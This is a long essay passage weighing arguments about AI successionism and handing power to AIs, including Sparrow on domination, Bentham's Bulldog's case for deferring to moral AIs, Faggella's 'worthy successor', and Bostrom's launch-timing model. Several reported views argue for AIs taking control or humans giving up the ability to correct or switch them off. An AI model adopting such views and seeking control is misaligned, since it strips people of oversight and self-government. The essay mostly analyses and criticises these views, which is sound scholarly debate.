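Hanson has a psychological explanation of the fear. In four decades of talking to audiences about the future, he has found that most people are vaguely optimistic until someone describes a distant future in detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually reassure themselves that it is all science fiction. In his view, language models have made this harder to believe, so people now fear a future that would always have frightened them if they had taken it seriously. He compares this to nuclear power, which the public turned against about fifty years ago, when it thought it could see a nuclear future unusually clearly.

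He also thinks people fear AIs because AIs are strange. When he asked people why they worried more about AIs with different values than about human descendants with different values, most said the descendants would share more of what they care about. He thought they couldn't really explain why.

Philosophers call this kind of explanation a debunking argument. It traces a belief to a cause that would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Suppose your grandmother says that every mushroom is poisonous. If you thought a particular mushroom had a 10% chance of being poisonous, her warning should not change your estimate, because she would have given it either way. A more careful neighbour might warn you about 90% of poisonous mushrooms and 30% of harmless ones. His warning about the same mushroom should raise your estimate from 10% to 25%.

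Knowing about your grandmother's habit doesn't make the mushroom safe, and a 10% chance of being poisoned is a good reason not to eat it. Her habit becomes irrelevant if a botanist identifies the mushroom as a death cap. Similarly, if Hanson is right about why most people fear AI, the number of people who fear it is poor evidence that it is dangerous. But this doesn't show that they are wrong, and it doesn't answer anyone who has a better reason to fear AI.

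### Who is afraid?

Some of the people who have done most to build AI are frightened of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, often called the godfather of AI, has put the chance that it will wipe out humanity at 10–20%. Many people who dislike new technology in general are probably frightened too, but if people feared AI mainly because they feared change, we would expect this group to be the most frightened.

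The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are also hard to describe as enemies of progress. They include senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One signer at OpenAI says he wants to eliminate death and disease, hopes for a galaxy with many artificial superintelligences, and will fight to prevent a permanent pause on AI. Another, Geoff Penington, says he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishes they were harder.

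The letter is limited evidence of fear. It asks only for the ability to slow down, and someone could sign it out of ordinary prudence, as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Mowshowitz says it shows that many employees are "terrified", but its wording isn't that strong. Most employees didn't sign. A count on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found signatures from 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. We don't know how many of the others disagreed, hadn't heard of it or worried about their jobs. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of whom withheld their names.

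Hanson could also reply that people may love new technology and still fear strange minds. An engineer who welcomes gene therapy and supersonic planes might fear AI because it is the first of these technologies that could replace her. But AI is also the first that could try to outwit her, so we would also expect her to welcome the others and fear AI if her fear were about the danger.

A better test is what would reassure someone who fears losing control. If she mainly disliked strangeness, evidence that an AI was safe would make little difference. One signer at Google DeepMind says that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, and that until they can, people need the option of slowing down. His worry depends on a problem that researchers could in principle solve. Altman's warning about pace also followed a specific event,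 the attack on Hugging Face, and not just reflection on how strange the future might be.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They broke each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where they contradicted each other. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

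About 40% of the root disagreements on existential risk were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. One of the optimists' main arguments was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Optimists who say this are relaxed because they don't expect a superior mind soon, not because they are more willing than other people to accept one.

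These results make it less likely that the dispute is only between people who like change and people who hate it. But they describe what people said, with no claim about why they said it. Someone who was simply frightened of the future could still express that fear as a forecast and sincerely believe the forecast was her reason. Podcast guests are also more used to giving reasons than most people, so the public's fears may be more like those Hanson describes.

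### Is successionism a way of feeling better?

Kulveit offers a psychological explanation of the other side. Most people who advance AI know the basic arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Even without a catastrophe, it is sad to imagine that human work and achievement will stop mattering. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and they have grown up with the idea that technology generally makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility that it will kill them.

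Successionism relieves all these tensions at once. If AIs are humanity's worthy heirs, an engineer who helps build them is a hero, history is moving in his direction, and the future will be good. Kulveit thinks ideas spread partly because they relieve such tensions, whether or not they are true. He expects the pressure to be greatest among the people closest to building powerful AI.

The man in Teslo's essay partly fits this account. He fears that everyone might die, but he works on the technology anyway and has concluded that nobody can stop it. He takes comfort in that inevitability, but he isn't a successionist, because he doesn't think rule by AI would be good in itself. The employees who signed the letter also fear the technology they work on, but they responded by asking for a way to slow down.

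Kulveit's account allows for this. He says that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension, and that people can also decide that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. That is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because it seems compatible with almost anything an AI researcher might believe. The theory is especially hard to apply to Sutton, who thinks the dangers are overblown. He may have no guilt to relieve, or he may hold that belief because it relieves his guilt.

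Kulveit says he is explaining why successionism spreads, not arguing that it is false. He does think it is false and dangerous, but gives his reasons separately. If his explanation is right, successionism becoming popular at AI companies would be weak evidence for it, just as widespread fear would be weak evidence of danger if Hanson is right. Kulveit's explanation would not weaken a good argument for successionism.

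Fear can also be comforting. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people who believe in AI risk enjoy feeling that they know an important secret. Someone certain of doom may also find that more bad news hardly hurts, and that she can't blame herself for failing to prevent it. Kulveit advises people to be suspicious of any surprisingly neat answer that makes them the hero. This applies equally to people who think they are saving the world from AI and those who think they are creating the world's next stage.

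In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) is suspicious of people who say that superintelligence is both inevitable and dangerous. He argues that technology "prophets" promote the idea that a godlike AI is coming and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. A company that persuades people of this can keep building the thing it warns them about. This is a good reason to discount what the heads of AI companies say about inevitability. It is a weaker reason to discount employees who ask the government for a way to slow their own employers down, although rules can also protect big companies from new competitors. People can benefit from warning about a real danger, so we can't find out how dangerous superintelligence is by studying the motives of those who warn about it.

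## If the successor were better than us, would anything be lost?

Most of the fear so far has been of a bad successor, or of one whose goodness nobody could check. Suppose instead that the successor really is wise and good, understands people very well, and wants things to go well for them. If someone still regretted its arrival, nobody could accuse them of doubting its superiority, because we have assumed that it is superior.

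Humans might live on under the successor's rule, perhaps very comfortably, or it might replace them until no people were left. Someone could be happy with the first future and appalled by the second.

### Kind masters

Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that once computers got control, we might never get it back, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this lucky outcome would be bad for us.

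His argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Republicans think a woman isn't free if somebody could stop her from doing what she wants whenever he liked. This is stricter than the common view that she is free as long as nobody actually stops her. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that it can interfere or not as it pleases, without having to take account of what the other wants or thinks.

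In England before 1870, the law gave a husband control of whatever his wife earned. Some husbands handed it all back and never asked how their wives spent it. A woman with such a husband was lucky, but she was spending the money with his permission, and she had a reason to keep him in a good mood.

Sparrow thinks a friendly superintelligence would have the same kind of power over all of humanity. He borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Humans would fail it because they would want to please the AI, as dogs work to please whoever feeds them. They would also find it harder to plan while wondering how the AI might react.

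The pandering and the worry would mostly disappear if everyone knew the AI was good. But Sparrow's main claim is about status, and he thinks it would hold even if the AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm us. We would still be at its mercy, because it could harm us if it wanted to. He thinks we would be free only if it could not act against our interests, and he doubts anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

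He admits this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, and it may push them too far. A grandmother who makes soup for her grandchildren could easily poison it. She never would, and it seems odd to say the children are less free because she could.

But a ruler with guaranteed good intentions would still decide what was good for us. Imagine a father who chooses his thirty-year-old daughter's job and flat, always means well, and is usually right. She can still complain that he makes her decisions for her, even if he will never turn nasty.

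### Are people free now?

Sutton's remark that most people already have little influence is a natural objection to Sparrow. A farmer in Kansas has one vote among more than 150 million in a presidential election. The government can tax him, and in a war it could conscript his son. If he already has so little influence over the government, he might lose nothing when a wise machine replaces the president, and public services might improve.

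Sparrow would answer that citizens can contest what a government does and, in the end, overthrow it. The farmer can't do this alone, but he could with enough other people. In 1989 the East German government had an army, a secret police force and a wall, and it still fell within weeks once enough people protested in the streets. People who worry about superintelligence expect it to thwart any attempt to limit its power, including a mass uprising.

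This answer is good, but it works only in countries where resistance has some chance. For someone in a well-organised dictatorship, rule by a kind AI would replace a bad master with a good one. A republican can accept that this would be a great improvement and still deny that it would make her free. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as we see that prospect as a threat and not a promise.

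Republicans also face the more general problem that any group strong enough to protect us from everyone else is strong enough to oppress us. That includes our neighbours, if enough of them act together, and we already depend on their not wanting to. *Against Against Handover*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about armies. Would-be tyrants in office can't get away with it, partly because soldiers believe in democracy and wouldn't obey them. If machines replaced the soldiers, whoever commanded the machines could take over. Alexander therefore suggests making military AIs loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person. He calls this "Kemalist AI", apparently after Kemal Atatürk, whose army came to see itself as the guardian of the Turkish republic. He says it isn't fundamentally different from relying on human soldiers, "just more final".

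The finality of handing over control seems important. Soldiers are citizens with families, and a new generation replaces them every few years. If their beliefs go wrong, their families can challenge them. A good AI army might be more reliable than a human one, but if it weren't, no human soldiers would be left to disobey orders.

### "Handoverism"

Alexander wrote his essay in October 2026 because he thought critics were confusing two ideas. True successionism, as he calls it, is the view that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or override their interests. Handoverism is the view that humans should put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. He finds handoverism plausible. He sees the state as a service provider, so he thinks we should use robot legislators if they did the job better than human ones, just as we would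 use robots to collect the rubbish. He asks whether you would vote for an AI presidential candidate that couldn't lie, wanted only to serve the public and was closer to your political views than any rival.

In November, Teslo read Alexander as favouring the most extreme of his five proposals, in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says a post from the investor Bill Gurley then helped the word spread. He also reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of the view. The estimate is hard to check, and Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks. Some of the view's appeal comes from fiction. In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, benevolent machines run a rich civilisation and people live well in their care. Elon Musk, who worried in 2015 that humans would end up as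 an AI's pet Labrador, now calls these books the best picture of a future with AI.

On 25 November, Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic think humans will and should safely hand over some authority instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* notes that the company disputed this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he held such a view. He wrote that people have claimed since ancient times that autocrats make better or faster decisions, but that even if this were true, it wouldn't justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying that the argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

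This is close to Sparrow's position, though Amodei is building the technology. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he separates governing people from tasks such as driving cars or designing drugs, and is happy for AI to do many of those tasks. The distinction is clear for driving but less clear for a system that decides which patients get a kidney or which businesses get a loan. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes a gradual loss of power through competition, much like the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. Humans could lose their primacy this way without anyone voting for a handover or even proposing one.

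### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), gives the fullest argument for deliberately handing control to AIs. He thinks AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people, and that the decisions ahead will require all three. His main concern is moral error. Past societies tortured prisoners, fought needless wars and oppressed people for their race or sex, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no mistakes that serious.

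He doesn't think it would be enough for AIs to advise humans, because humans would ignore the advice they most needed. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. He compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, for years the best chess player in the world.

He would hand over most important decisions only to AIs that met six conditions:

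- There is strong evidence that they aren't hiding other motives.
- They are very good at moral philosophy and want to find the truth.
- They remain willing to change their values and don't want to lock them in.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are far more intelligent than humans.
- They have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and then in a period of advising humans on larger ones.

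The chess comparison works because Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, whereas in politics people often disagree about the goal. An AI might know exactly how a new motorway would affect journey times, birds and house prices, but the villagers could still reasonably want to decide whether to live beside it. Bentham's Bulldog expects even such questions to have right answers, or at least a reasonable compromise between people's values, and thinks the AIs could find them.

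He has three replies to the complaint that a handover would disenfranchise humans. One is that nearly all minds may be digital in the future, so denying them political rights would disenfranchise far more minds than a handover would. Giving them votes might itself produce a handover, since they would outnumber us. But giving each mind one vote is fair only if nobody can win an election by creating voters. The owner of a large data centre could perhaps create millions of digital voters in an afternoon, far faster than people can raise children to voting age.

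Another reply is that humans could keep complete control of the solar system while AIs used the rest of the universe for whatever is morally best. Few people have plans for other galaxies, so they would be giving up very little. This might satisfy almost everyone who is worried about how humans would live. It wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, because the AIs would have nearly all the resources and could take the solar system back, so humans would control it only as long as the AIs allowed.

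He also suggests that the quality of a government's decisions may be all that matters about it. We don't let children vote, and we don't ask the public which cancer treatments to develop. But children can expect to vote when they grow up, while people living under a superintelligence would have no such prospect.

Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to be reversible, through some legal process that let humans take back control. If that process worked, humans could contest the AIs' decisions and remove them from power, and Sparrow would have much less to object to. It would work only as long as the AIs stepped down when the law required it, which perhaps they would, since we are assuming that they are good.

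Some people support rule by AI mainly because they expect the alternative to be worse. Wisdom of Crowds' *Humanity Matters* describes an essay in which Tom Davidson argues that AI is likely to concentrate power, and that if it does, we should prefer AI rulers to human ones because evolution made humans selfish. If those were the only choices, Sparrow's argument would give us no reason to choose the humans, since they would dominate us too.

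### What it would cost to keep a superior mind obedient

It would be convenient to have a superior mind that did as we told it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tries to show what this would involve by imagining that ants had somehow got humans to serve them, and writing the humans' memoirs.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They do only what ants can understand, so they never learn about disease, and when the ants begin dying in large numbers they have no idea what to do. He then gives the humans various kinds of freedom:

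- Humans who are free to act as they like, but who feel satisfied when they kill an anteater, start farming anteaters so that they can kill more of them.
- Humans who are allowed only to pass on information can tell the ants where to find food, but not what a fungus is.
- Humans who may take only actions that an ant would recognise steer infected ants away from the colony. They could develop an antifungal, but that is forbidden, and many colonies collapse.
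- Humans who may do anything except alter the ants' way of life cover other planets with laboratories to protect anthills on Earth. The ants might have liked to see the other planets, but that would have meant changing the anthills.
- In the last of these memoirs, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light.

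The humans can't help the ants much if they only do things that ants understand, but if they go further, the ants are no longer really in charge, even if the humans are devoted to them. Conitzer doesn't think there is a completely satisfactory way out. So if a superintelligence were to us what we are to ants, keeping it fully obedient might mean missing out on cures that we would never think to ask for. Keeping it obedient might also be unfair to the superintelligence, but Conitzer says he is arguing neither for nor against its freedom.

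But we may not be much like the ants. An ant can't learn what a fungus is, while a person who has never heard of one can learn in five minutes. If Deutsch is right about what people can in principle understand, we could eventually follow a superintelligence's plans, though it might take longer than we had. We also don't need to follow every detail. Most patients couldn't say how a general anaesthetic works, but they can understand the risks and consent. A superintelligence could similarly propose things that had never occurred to us and leave us free to refuse. We would sometimes refuse things that would have been good for us, as patients do.

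### Consent, and being needed

Teslo thinks even the happy versions of handover are closer to a dystopia. She asks what democracy would mean if people no longer decided civilisation's direction, and at what point most of humanity would consent to this.

If people consented in a fair worldwide referendum, that would answer part of her objection. But a child born the following year would live under the result without having voted, and could never vote to change it. People are also born under constitutions they didn't vote for, but they can amend those. John Stuart Mill thought that respect for freedom doesn't oblige us to let a man sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Voters who permanently handed power to an AI would be giving up other people's freedom as well as their own.

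She also complains that nobody has satisfactorily explained how people would remain useful to one another if AI permanently displaced human labour. A retired nurse who takes soup to a sick neighbour is glad partly because he needs it. If a machine has already made him better soup and checked his temperature, her visit is still kind, but he doesn't need the soup.

Much of what people do for each other doesn't depend on their being the best at it. A boy wants his father to read him a story, even if a machine does the voices better. People still play chess, although computers beat all of them. The loss would probably be greatest for people whose self-worth depends on doing necessary work. A kind successor might leave some of that work for them, but they might feel patronized if they knew it was doing so on purpose.

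### If there were no more people

Alexander and Bentham's Bulldog want humans to survive, but the philosopher Derek Shiller argued in a 2017 article, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, that if we can create artificial beings who would live better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction so that the Earth's resources could go to them. He reasoned that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so at a fairly small sacrifice to ourselves, and that we may one day be able to create beings with whatever mental and physical traits we choose.

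Humanity could end without anyone dying early if people stopped having children. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Earth can support either ten billion people whose lives score 6 out of 10 for how well they go, or ten billion artificial beings whose lives score 9. The totals are 60 billion and 90 billion, so if we care only about totals, the world of artificial beings is better.

People who reject this reasoning often say that nobody benefits from being created. If we keep having children, the artificial beings never exist, so they aren't missing anything. On this view, their good lives would be no reason to give up ours. Shiller's argument is easier to accept if we care how much happiness there will be but not who has it. But a couple who want a baby wouldn't usually change their minds if they heard that another couple's baby would be happier.

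Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls a similar ideal the "worthy successor". In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reports on an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held about it in New York in September 2025. He told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared humanity to a torch and consciousness to its flame, and said that if AI could carry the flame further, perhaps we should let it. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because the AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

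Faggella defines a worthy successor as a being with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value than all of humanity. Of these, only moral value gives us a reason to make way for it, since a very capable and durable being might be worthless or cruel. He has said that the two traits that matter most to him are consciousness and the ability to keep developing new powers and exploring what is possible.

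Even if we accept these criteria, it isn't clear why humans should go, since creating a successor doesn't require us to disappear. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI civilisation that left us the Sun and took the rest would give up at most a hundred-billionth of them. That is a very small loss, even for someone who wants as much valuable experience as possible. Shiller assumes that we would be competing for one planet, but a wise and good successor would presumably look elsewhere before asking us to leave.

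### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

According to Samuel, the Google co-founder Larry Page thought we should let digital minds take over, and in 2015 he accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. The word compares a preference for one's own species to racism. Musk seems to have softened since. According to Teslo, he now thinks humanity could count it as a success if superintelligence reached other stars. He calls humans a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer's operating system.

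Page's accusation would be fair against someone willing to torture a conscious machine because it wasn't human. If two beings suffer equally, it is hard to see why it should matter that only one has human DNA. But Musk was refusing to give up humanity's place, and that isn't prejudice, just as a mother isn't prejudiced against a cleverer and nicer family because she won't give them her house.

Sutton makes a related mistake in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He compares AIs to children and asks whether we would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. When he was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". But people who want their children to live are rarely thinking about DNA. The comparison with children also doesn't support letting AIs kill us, because we don't let children kill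 their parents, however gifted the children are.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which humans either matter or don't, so people can care especially about humans without believing, falsely, that we are important to the universe. He also thought it was misleading to compare this preference to racism. A racist who is asked to justify himself usually makes false claims about the other race, such as that its members are stupid or dishonest. But people openly give "because she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, and that reason doesn't rest on a further claim of that kind.

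Williams imagined that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens came to Earth and concluded that things would go better without us. He didn't think we would have to agree, even if their calculation was correct. He thought the only question left at that point would be which side we were on.

Williams's argument is a good reply to people who say that impartial reason requires us to step aside. It is less good as a general guide, because nationalists also ask which side people are on. A father may feed his own children first, but he may not let the neighbours' children starve so that he can buy his own children luxuries. Similarly, the argument can permit us to continue to exist without permitting us to mistreat conscious machines.

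Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us," and doesn't come from some cosmic vantage point. This undermines Faggella's appeal to what he calls cosmic questions, but someone who believes in moral truths of the kind discussed earlier would reject it. And if the successors were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them too, so her reply gives us a reason to keep humans in the world but not a reason to exclude other minds.

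### Would anyone be there?

A successor could govern wisely without being conscious. It might predict what hurts us and prevent it, even if it had never felt pain itself. If humans were still alive to benefit, they might not mind that it wasn't conscious.

Whether the successor was conscious would matter far more if it replaced us. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society with astonishing technology and nobody there to benefit, and compared it to Disneyland without children. Galaxies full of machines that felt nothing would contain no joy. Anyone who thinks good lives require experience should regard that future as empty. So should Faggella, because his argument is about spreading consciousness and none would remain.

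Suppose we were sure that human lives were conscious, but thought there was only a 30% chance that the successor's lives would be. If only good experience mattered and the number of lives were the same, the successor's lives would have to be more than three times as good as ours to make the exchange worthwhile on average. Even then, there would be a 70% chance of ending all the experience we knew about and replacing it with none.

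It would also be hard to find out whether a successor had feelings. A system that has learned from billions of pages by people who describe their feelings can probably describe feelings whether or not it has any. The researcher who was content for the human spirit to live on in AIs may be right that our words would survive, but that isn't much comfort to people who wouldn't survive with them.

Consciousness also matters to the first case. When Bentham's Bulldog counts the digital minds that a handover would help, he assumes that they can enjoy and suffer. If they can do neither, he has nobody to weigh against the humans who lose their say.

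### Replaced by our own descendants

Humans might also disappear by turning into something else. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, distinguishes between replacement by AIs separate from us and replacement by posthumans that we become, for example by uploading our minds to computers. People horrified by the first often look forward to the second, but Torres points out that *Homo sapiens* could end either way.

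The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* reports that Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that we could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. The article calls the results of such a merger "digital posthumans", who would have no bodies, wouldn't age, and could share memories so easily that they might stop being separate individuals. It also discusses who would get to merge, and expresses doubt that the rich would take everyone else with them.

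The distinction between gradual change and replacement matters to individuals, because a person might survive changing gradually but would not survive being replaced by a machine. If an uploaded woman were conscious, remembered her wedding and still loved her husband, she would have kept much of what most people want to preserve. Philosophers disagree about whether she would have survived or the computer would only have made a good copy of her.

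Samuel agrees with the successionists that people won't look the same in a thousand or a million years. She criticises the kind of humanism that values only humans as they are now, because humans have always changed. But if our descendants gave up their bodies, their separate memories and their interest in one another, it would make little practical difference that they had once been us.

### Which losses would remain?

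Some losses depend on how the successor arrives. Under nearly every moral view, it would be a serious harm if the successor killed people who wanted to live or prevented people from having children. Someone who cared only about total happiness might think the harm was worthwhile, but would still have to count it as a loss. Most people wouldn't call a successor good if it did these things, so assuming it is good rules out much of what they fear.

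However kind the successor was, humans would lose self-government, because they would no longer have the final say. Republican political philosophers think that would be a disaster in itself, while someone who sees government purely as a service might not count it as a loss at all. Many people fall between these views. They want a say in how they live and would be sorry to lose it, even if they would give it up to abolish cancer. A good successor would take this wish into account and might leave many decisions to us. But we would make them only because it let us, a little like a child enjoying a game of draughts that her uncle is letting her win.

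If everyone willingly stopped having children and a conscious successor took over, it would be difficult to name anyone who had been wronged. Whether anything would be lost then depends on whether human life has value beyond the amount of well-being in it, which is more contested. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to keep particular valuable things even when we could exchange them for something of greater value. A widower who remarries may be happier than ever, and his second wife may be kinder and funnier than his first, but he has still lost his first wife. Someone who feels this way about humanity can accept that its successor would be better in every way and still want there to be people.

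## How much control over successors is it reasonable to want?

People who want humanity to last, and to have some say in its own affairs, need some control over whatever succeeds it. Critics often treat this as a wish to run the whole future, but it could be any of four wishes:

- to direct everything the successor does;
- to keep the ability to correct it, by overruling it, retraining it or switching it off;
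- to shape its values once, as parents do, and then let it go its own way;
- to make any transfer of power voluntary, so that the successor takes over only if people agree.

A woman handing over the family restaurant to her daughter can keep different amounts of control. She can direct everything, telephoning every morning to settle the menu. She can stay out of the kitchen but keep the lease in her own name, so that she can still step in when something goes badly wrong. Or she can give up the lease too, and trust that she has brought up her daughter to pay the suppliers and keep the fridges cold. Whichever she chooses, she would object if her daughter changed the locks and took over without her consent.

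Patel's comparison with raising children is mostly about shaping values. Sutton asked him whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton himself wanted change to be voluntary.

The two wishes overlap. A successor that took power only by consent would have to accept a refusal and tell people the truth about what they were agreeing to, and somebody would have to teach it to do both. Patel also said he wanted AIs' values to be "steerable", which goes beyond ordinary parenting, since a mother can't adjust the character of her thirty-year-old son. So he seems to want some ability to correct AIs as well.

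In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson objects that control would take "unprecedented powers over descendants". His objection applies mainly to directing everything, and isn't a reason against bringing AIs up well or asking for consent. It has some force against a permanent power to correct AIs. But there is a precedent for a temporary power, because parents have always had a great deal of power over small children and given it up in stages.

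### Protecting the future without planning it

Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky calling for a global ban on advanced AI, wants far more intervention than Patel does, but he doesn't want to decide what the future will be like. He thinks a small group may one day have to do something drastic to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. He thinks the group should then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves people free to learn and change their minds. In his view, it would be a tragedy if any modern society fixed its present morals permanently, as it would have been if the Romans had fixed theirs.

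Similarly, a trustee who looks after an orphan's inheritance stops other people from stealing the money, but he doesn't decide what she will spend it on when she grows up.

Trustees sometimes embezzle, though, and a group strong enough to protect the future would also be strong enough to take it for itself. Soares thinks that serious alignment researchers don't want to impose their own values, but that is weak protection if a government or an investor takes over the project. It is also hard to leave the future completely open, because that would allow torture, which most people would want to rule out. Still, forbidding a few terrible things would leave later generations far more freedom than imposing a detailed plan.

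### Is a delay worth what it costs?

Control usually takes time, because researchers need to test a system and people need to agree to a handover. Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of disaster, and that five more years of safety work would cut this to 8%. The delay would raise the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 92%, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the value of a good outcome by less than 2%.

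For someone who weighs the interests of everyone who might ever live, the five-year delay is a small loss. If a good outcome would give humanity another million years, five years is 0.0005% of that, and the extra safety is worth 4,000 times as much.

A sixty-year-old who counts only her own life may not want to delay the launch of a superintelligence that she hopes would cure ageing. If a five-year delay raises the chance of surviving the launch from 90% to 92%, but she has about a 5% chance of dying during the delay, her chance of surviving to benefit falls to 95% × 92%, or about 87%. She should want the launch today. A twenty-five-year-old with a 0.5% chance of dying during the delay would have a 91.5% chance if the launch waited, so she should prefer to wait even if she is just as selfish.

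The older woman is impatient because of the cure. If she would live another 25 years with or without a superintelligence, launching today would shorten her life by two and a half years on average, and launching later would shorten it by about a year and a half. She would then want the delay too, unless she expected the superintelligence to make her life far better.

Binder (2021) found a similar conflict in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Because humanity faces other risks while it waits, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. But selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even greater risks. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, presumably because such people would respond by launching sooner.

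### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if a superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching today rather than never increases life expectancy when

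(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch would give people only 60 years, the limit drops to about 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety work keeps reducing the risk. His rule is roughly to keep waiting while another year of safety work saves more expected life than people lose by waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. According to the formula in his appendix:

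- If safety work cuts the risk by a fifth each year, the best wait is a little over three years, by which time it is just under 10%.
- If safety work cuts it by 90% each year, the best wait is about 15 months, because the work is soon done.
- If safety work cuts it by only 5% each year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little.

This simple version of his model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. But the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people's deaths are decades away. Correcting this wouldn't always change the answer. In the earlier example, about 4% of people would still die during the five-year delay, which would reduce the risk by only two percentage points.

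Critics complained that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't call the paper's point of view correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise the risk to humanity's long-term future, but left this out because the paper was already so long, according to the introduction to the online version.

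The paper also doesn't predict what older people will want. Bostrom notes that an old woman may prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man may want to hurry for the sake of his grandparents. Häggström mentions in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He finds the case for speed "abhorrent", though he is close to the age at which a selfish person might want to hurry, depending on how dangerous they think the launch would be.

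### How likely do people think disaster is?

Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Tegmark told CBS News that if people allow an unrestricted race to build billions of superintelligent robots, the chance that we lose control in the next few decades is "way above 50%". These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Hubinger's is about extinction and Tegmark's is about loss of control if the race is unrestricted.

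Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and objects to treating it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a single estimate of the risk isn't much help in deciding whether to wait. The decision in the example depended on the drop from 10% to 8%. A drop from 50% to 49% would be a weaker reason to wait five years, even though the total risk is much greater. Public estimates are nearly always of the total risk, and people seldom say how much they think a year's delay would reduce it.

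### Why keep a way back?

A woman who moves in with her boyfriend may keep her own flat for three months, even if she doesn't expect the relationship to fail. If it does fail, the rent will have been well worth paying. Otherwise, she can give up the flat later.

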